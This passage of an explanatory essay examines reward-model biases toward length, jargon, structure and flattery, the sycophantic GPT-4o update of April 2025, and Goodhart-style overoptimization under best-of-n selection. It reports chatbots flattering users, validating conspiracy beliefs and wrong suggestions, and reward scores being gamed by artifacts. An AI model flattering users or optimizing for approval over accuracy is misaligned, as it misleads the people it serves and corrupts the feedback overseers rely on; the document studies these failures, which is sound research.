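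Adjustment corrects only for the features that somebody measured, and it can also remove too much. If good answers are longer because they contain more useful facts, comparing answers of equal length hides part of what made them good.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

Bharadwaj and colleagues edited the responses instead. GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to add one feature, such as unnecessary length, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites, so that any polish rewriting adds would be in both.

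The researchers did this for 100 questions per feature and gave the pairs to four open reward models. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority judgment was used. Crowd workers judged four of the features, and the researchers judged vagueness themselves because the questions needed expertise.

| Feature added | Reward models chose the edited version | People chose it | Models disagreed with the majority |
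|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | under 44% |
| Structure, such as lists | 89.5% | about as often | 13% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% |
| Flattery | slightly less often than people | about 50% | 41% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | over 50% |

(The limit for length follows from the other rates and the average of 39.4%.)

The reward models chose the more structured version about as often as people did, but they chose the longer version nearly twice as often and the version with more jargon more than twice as often. On jargon, they agreed with people no more than they would have if their choices had been unrelated to people's, which would have produced disagreement on about 49% of pairs. General-purpose language models used as judges did worse than the reward models on flattery, choosing the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time.

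The human judgments are less reliable than they look in the table. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people voting by coin toss would be unanimous a quarter of the time and score 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 75%, or slightly less if they could also vote for a tie, as the raters could. The raters scored 72% for length and 74% for flattery. As a group they leaned toward the shorter versions, but the majority on any single pair may depend heavily on which three people voted. The 41% disagreement rate on flattery is therefore weak evidence that the models were wrong. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 86%, but those raters knew what the study was testing.

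The edits also changed more than one thing. In an example about exercise, the "longer" version adds new facts, some of them in jargon, about jogging, a daily minimum of 30 minutes and the stress hormone cortisol. In an example of vagueness, the vague answer is organized under labels such as "Data Utilization", while the specific one is in ordinary paragraphs. The models gave structured answers higher scores, so some vague answers may have scored higher because of their layout.

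### Newer models and longer answers

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested reward models for length bias on school mathematics problems, whose answers are right or wrong regardless of raters' taste. Each problem had an incorrect solution (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). Padding the correct solution should not change how often a reward model prefers it to the incorrect one.

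None of the five reward models did. An older model chose correct solutions no more often than chance when they were short, but much more often when they were padded. Several newer models, trained on data selected to discourage verbosity, did the reverse and sometimes preferred a concise wrong solution to a long correct one. One of these, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. Its scores on that benchmark's varied responses still correlated positively with length (0.27). Someone who looked only at this correlation would have concluded that the model favored long answers too much, and by correcting for that might have made its bias against them worse.

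Fein and colleagues reduced the problem without retraining the models. They found the direction in each model's internal numbers that separates padded from concise solutions and removed it. In the older model, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Agreement with the user was harder to remove. The researchers took questions that each reward model could answer and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favored the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The clearest case was a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which followed correct suggestions 99.6% of the time and wrong ones 58%. The older model's results are harder to interpret. It followed wrong suggestions 63% of the time but correct ones only 60%, although it had answered all these questions correctly without a suggestion.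 Its errors seem to come as much from the extra text itself as from a preference for agreement. Removing a direction, as was done for length, reduced agreement with wrong suggestions but also made other results worse, such as agreement with correct ones.

### How far the training data explain the bias

Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models amplify slight patterns in their training data. On the edited pairs, the added features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's. In the training pairs, responses with a list beat responses without one 65.5% of the time, and responses with jargon beat those without it 54.4% of the time.

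The data plausibly explain the preference for structure, but the models need not have amplified it. If a model's only information is that lists win 65.5% of the time, it will be right most often by choosing the list every time. The edited pairs are meant to differ only in structure, so even a tiny bonus for lists could decide nearly all of them. Choosing the list 89.5% of the time shows that the bonus exists, but not that it is large. Researchers could measure its size by comparing it with the usual score gap between two natural responses.

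Jargon fits the explanation less well. The models chose it in 47.5% of the edited pairs, less often than it won in training. The gap between the models and the crowd workers arises mainly because the workers disliked jargon so much. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a feature is more noticeable when it is isolated. Jargon in natural responses may also come with expertise that people value, whereas the edits added only the jargon.

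*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) describes how a mild pattern can become a general rule. Reward models learn that longer or more compliant responses tend to win, and memorize the training pairs in which such responses lost. This makes training accuracy look good, but the models have no memorized exceptions for unfamiliar pairs, so they apply the simple rule. The models also memorized features of how people built the datasets, such as which chatbot wrote a response.

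### A correction that helps with two features

To correct the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o to add each feature to the losing response in training pairs where neither response had it. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature, in which the edited response always lost.

| Feature | Change in how often models chose the edited version | Change in disagreement with people (95% interval) |
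|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 points | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. But the improvement is clear only for vagueness and jargon, and the researchers had supplied the human judgments on vagueness. The models had already agreed with people about structure, and the correction probably made them agree less. That is to be expected, because the more structured response loses in every example, so the examples can't teach a model when a list is useful.

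GPT-4o made both the training and test edits, using the same instructions to add each feature. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to GPT-4o's way of writing jargon or vague prose, much as the question-answering models had learned the habits of particular question writers. Testing on edits by people or a different language model would show how much of the improvement carries over.

### Finding features nobody listed

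All of these tests look for a feature that researchers already suspected of affecting the results. Movva and colleagues instead looked for features automatically. They turned each response into a list of numbers and took the difference between the two lists in each pair. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input from a few reusable features, to describe these differences with 32 features, about four of them active in any pair. They used a language model to name each feature from examples. Finally, they estimated how each feature affected people's choices, holding the difference in length constant.

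Averaged over seven datasets, these features predicted the choices with an AUROC of 0.672, against 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. Movva and colleagues report this as 67% of the reward model's gain over chance. Like the 15 points out of 25, the figure describes the labels and doesn't show that the reward model uses the same features. One dataset, in which raters had explained their choices, provides better evidence that the features matter to people. At least one of the active features matched the explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive ones.

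Other methods search the reward model itself. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose and refine possible biases. They found that one leading open reward model often favors responses with redundant spacing or invented facts. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for 50 scored pairs and tested them with counterfactuals, which left six suspected biases. Probably no one would have thought to test for redundant spacing, and hardly anyone would defend it as part of helpfulness.

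### When length and structure help

A preference for length and lists is easier to defend. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* observes that people usually prefer more detailed and comprehensive responses, which are also longer. A list can make instructions easier to follow. If detail and structure are part of what makes an answer helpful, a reward model may be right to favor them, and removing the preference will do harm.

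There is evidence that correcting for length can do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 study in which two methods of removing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which raters wanted the longer response. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), reweighting the training data by length alone cut accuracy on easy pairs by 41 points, to 46.3%, worse than guessing, but raised accuracy on hard pairs to 72.0%.

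Asking people to compare an answer with an edited version of it can help separate a useful feature from one that only accompanies it. If people prefer an answer with more facts but don't prefer one that states the same facts in more words, they value the information, and length is only a sign of it. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, people chose the longer version only a third of the time but chose the structured version about as often as the models did. For those raters and questions, extra length was mostly padding and structure was an improvement.

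However, these judgments can't establish what "helpful" should mean. The crowd workers only had to pick the response they preferred. They disliked jargon, but the instruction for adding it was to write for "a technically proficient audience", and a panel of specialists might have voted differently. About half of the votes on flattery went to the flattering version. Some of that flattery was helpful if "helpful" means pleasing the user, but probably none of it was if the word means informing the user. Even a unanimous vote for flattery wouldn't settle the meaning, because users can like a response that misleads them. This danger became public with an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

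Different groups of raters also want different things. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users favor jokes and informal language, while raters for two other datasets dislike them. LMArena voters strongly dislike refusals, but Anthropic's raters preferred responses that deflected unethical requests.

In the mathematics test, the task was to be correct, so preferring a short wrong solution to a long correct one is a mistake regardless of anyone's views on length. In *RMGAP*, each prompt specifies the style the user wants, so a terse legal definition can be right for one prompt and wrong for the next. Developers who haven't said what they mean by "helpful", or to whom, can still measure how far a reward model's judgments differ from those of a particular group of raters, but they have no basis for saying whether the model or the raters are wrong.

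## What optimization exposed: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers use a reward model's scores to train a chatbot, so any mistake in the scores can spread to the chatbot's answers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update used a training signal based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

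### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gave a short explanation on April 29. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on May 2 with details of the training and testing.

In the last stage of training, OpenAI has the model answer prompts, rates the answers with several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that higher-rated answers become more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, among other things. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of each user, and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users.

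Before the launch, offline evaluations on fixed sets of test questions generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet none of the tests required for a launch measured it. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' positive reactions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

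The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behavior, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model, and it had just trained the model partly on those ratings. A model trained to get more thumbs-up should get more of them whether or not its answers have improved. The only warning came from the expert testers, who used a different method, as Campbell and Fiske would have advised.

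OpenAI then changed its review process. It promised to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates.

### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI is much less certain about what caused the sycophancy than about what it changed, what its tests showed and why it launched the model. In its second account, it calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says that the changes "may have played a part" in combination. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases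 but had no evidence that it did so broadly. In its first account, OpenAI had said more bluntly that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

To test these suspicions, OpenAI could retrain the model several times, leaving out one change each time, and compare how sycophantic the resulting models were. Neither account reports such an experiment. Even this experiment might not identify a single cause, because if the changes did harm only in combination, leaving out any one of them could fix the problem, and each would look like the cause.

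Later research on other models makes the suspicion about memory more plausible, though it doesn't show that memory affected GPT-4o in the same way. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models for inappropriate agreement, which means going along with a claim the model should correct. Putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

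### What a thumbs-up records

A thumbs-up records that someone who chose to rate a response liked it at that moment. It doesn't record why, and neither does a rater's choice between two responses. This feedback is still useful because, as OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

The evidence is mixed on how much people like sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also had more trust in a sycophantic model's abilities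 and integrity. But in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people slightly disliked a chatbot made more sycophantic than usual, possibly because companies have already adjusted their models to the amount of flattery users like.

The choices in existing preference datasets lean only slightly toward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model grade how strongly each response validated the user. In Anthropic's data, the preferred response was more validating in 35.5% of pairs and less validating in 24.9%, with the rest tied. Excluding ties, the more validating response was preferred 59% of the time in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena, but only 52% of the time in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

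The preference for validation was often strongest when agreement was appropriate, such as when the user stated a correct fact. This weakens the simple claim that human feedback teaches flattery, though a model could still learn from such data to agree in general. The preference also depended on the type of rater. When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favored the more validating response by 23 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favored the less validating one.

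People may also change their minds after rating an answer. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, describes about 50 cases in which people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and many soon regretted it. The study also found that users tend to rate conversations favorably even when the conversations could distort their beliefs, values or actions. These ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer.

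In its first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which might catch regrets of this kind. But in another group of about 50 cases, users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and other distorted ideas that Claude had validated, and most still believed them. If asked again later, those users would probably give another thumbs-up.

### Choosing the best of 100

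Even a mild preference for agreement can have a large effect once developers optimize for it. The simplest way to optimize is best-of-*n* sampling, in which a model writes *n* responses and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one.

Suppose a response's score is the sum of its quality and an artifact, such as flattery, and that these are independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the highest-scoring of 100 responses raises the score by an average of 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5.

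Quality accounts for half of the score's variance, so it also accounts for half of the gain. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. For averages of 0, it is:

expected quality at a given score = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of artifact)

Now suppose that a second score consists entirely of artifact, with a variance of 2, and has nothing to do with quality.

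| Responses to choose from | Gain in either score | Gain in quality, first score | Gain in quality, second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0 |

A developer who plots only the score will see the same healthy curve in both cases. Accuracy on held-out labels can't distinguish the two cases either if the raters' choices follow the score, because both reward models then predict those choices equally well. To see the difference, someone has to judge the quality of the chosen responses in another way.

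People rarely optimize inputs against an ordinary classifier's score. The photographs in the criminality studies came from fixed collections, and nobody made new ones to raise the "criminal" score. If someone generated thousands of faces and kept those with the highest scores, the selected images might show the texture of a scanned print instead of anything about the person. Optimization finds cases that are rare or absent in the original data, including those where the score is the worst measure of the construct.

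### When large artifacts are more common

A normal curve makes extreme artifacts very rare. Suppose instead that the artifact exceeds 10 in one response in 100 and exceeds 100 in one in 10,000. (In general, it exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*², for any *x* of at least 1.) Quality still follows the same normal curve. Choosing the best of 100 now raises the score by about 16 but quality by only about 0.3. Choosing the best of 10,000 raises the score by about 175, but the gain in quality falls to about 0.03. The chosen response is nearly always the one with the largest artifact, so its quality is close to average.

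Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this result. If the error in a score is independent of quality and has a much heavier tail, selecting ever higher scores eventually gives no gain in quality at all. If the tails are light enough, quality keeps rising. They examined two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed, which is mildly reassuring. But they also think error and quality are probably not independent in practice.

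Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Optimizing such a measure can waste effort, but it can also do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the useless case "weak" and the harmful case "strong". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example of the harmful case in which large errors in the measure tend to occur where the true goal is low, so selecting for a high score pushes the goal toward its minimum. Flattery could work like this if praise replaces a needed correction.

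### Experiments with a "gold" model

Measuring these effects with people would take many judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as a stand-in for human raters. They treated its scores, which they called "gold", as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, and then optimized against the proxies.

The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimization. For best-of-*n*, a simple formula fitted the gold score well:

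gold score = *d* × (α − β × *d*), where *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the responses from what the model would normally write, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. But *d* grows so slowly with *n* that if the peak came at *n* = 100, the gold score would return to its starting level only at about 5 million responses, far more than the 60,000 the team tried. Larger proxies and more training data generally improved the gold scores.

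Independent, normally distributed noise would have slowed the gains but not reversed them, as in the first worked example. Gao and colleagues suspect that responses unlike those the proxy was trained on mainly caused the fall. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a much larger gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the highest gold score a proxy can reach grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to that quantity, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases the gain by only about 40%. For their smallest proxies, the plain logarithm fitted about as well. They compare the process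 to using noisy information to pick the best of many normal draws, similar to the example above.

### Does accuracy predict the result?

More accurate reward models tend to choose better responses when selection is mild. *RewardBench 2* (2025) used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses to tasks in mathematics, coding and other areas. The models' accuracy on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose.

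*RewardBench 2* used 17 reward models to train a language model with reinforcement learning and found that their accuracy predicted the results poorly. Reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results, while some of the highest-scoring ones did badly because they had started from a different base model than the language model being trained. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives one reason why an accurate reward model can train a language model poorly. If it gives nearly the same score to everything the language model is likely to write, training is slow, however accurately it ranks the responses. The same reward model may give clearly different scores to another language model's responses.

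*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying case. Two reward models that explain their choices in writing had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks (74.1% and 74.7% on one). The team used each to train a copy of the same language model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one model's scores on outside tests improved while the other's collapsed.

The reward model behind the collapse chose the right response for the wrong reason more often than the other reward model did, such as by preferring a comforting answer because it used bullet points. On one benchmark, this was true of 59% of its correct choices, against 40% for the other model. Lai and colleagues report that ordinary accuracy correlated with the quality of the trained models at only 0.22 to 0.38, while a stricter score that also required the right reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96.

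Much of that contrast comes from the one run that collapsed. In the six other runs that Lai and colleagues report, the correlations are 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. So accuracy was fairly informative except in the run where a warning was most needed. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, supplied the "right" reasons and wrote most of them to fit the known answer.

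*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also found a weak link between benchmark scores and the results of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was 0.37 for its own benchmark and lower for two older ones. All its rank correlations are values that six reward models could produce, and if there were only six, even 0.37 is compatible with no relationship. By contrast, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a language model trained with one of its reward models outperformed those trained with a baseline reward model. In a separate check against human judgments, the best of its reward models agreed with people 81.2% of the time.

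### Without a gold score

In the gold-model experiments, anything the gold model scores higher counts as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. If a construct has no coherent referent, there is no true value for the labels to differ from.

Suppose someone trained a gold model on the fortune-teller's "old soul" verdicts and then trained a smaller proxy on the gold model's labels. Optimizing against the proxy could make the gold score rise and then fall, as in the real experiments. The fall would show that the proxy had stopped tracking the gold model, but it wouldn't show that old souls exist.

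Developers can still have people who didn't supply the training labels judge whether optimized responses are better than ordinary ones, without telling them which is which. In the worked example with normal curves, a perfect judge of quality would prefer the highest-scoring of 100 responses to a fresh one about 92% of the time if quality accounts for half the score's variance, but only 50% of the time if the score is all artifact. Repeating the comparison at several values of *n* would show whether the judges' preference grows with the score.

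If most judges prefer the ordinary responses, optimization has probably amplified an artifact. If the judges disagree with one another, as the experts on research proposals did, optimizing the score may be changing the responses in ways that people have no common standard for judging. And if they agree that the responses improved, they may still share a taste for a quality such as confident prose. These cases can be easier to tell apart with narrower questions, such as whether the facts are right or whether people who followed the advice later regretted it.

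Before OpenAI's April launch, users in the A/B test and expert testers both judged the new version, and the two groups disagreed. Asking both groups whether it corrected users' mistakes as often as the old version would have resolved the disagreement better than counting how many users liked it.
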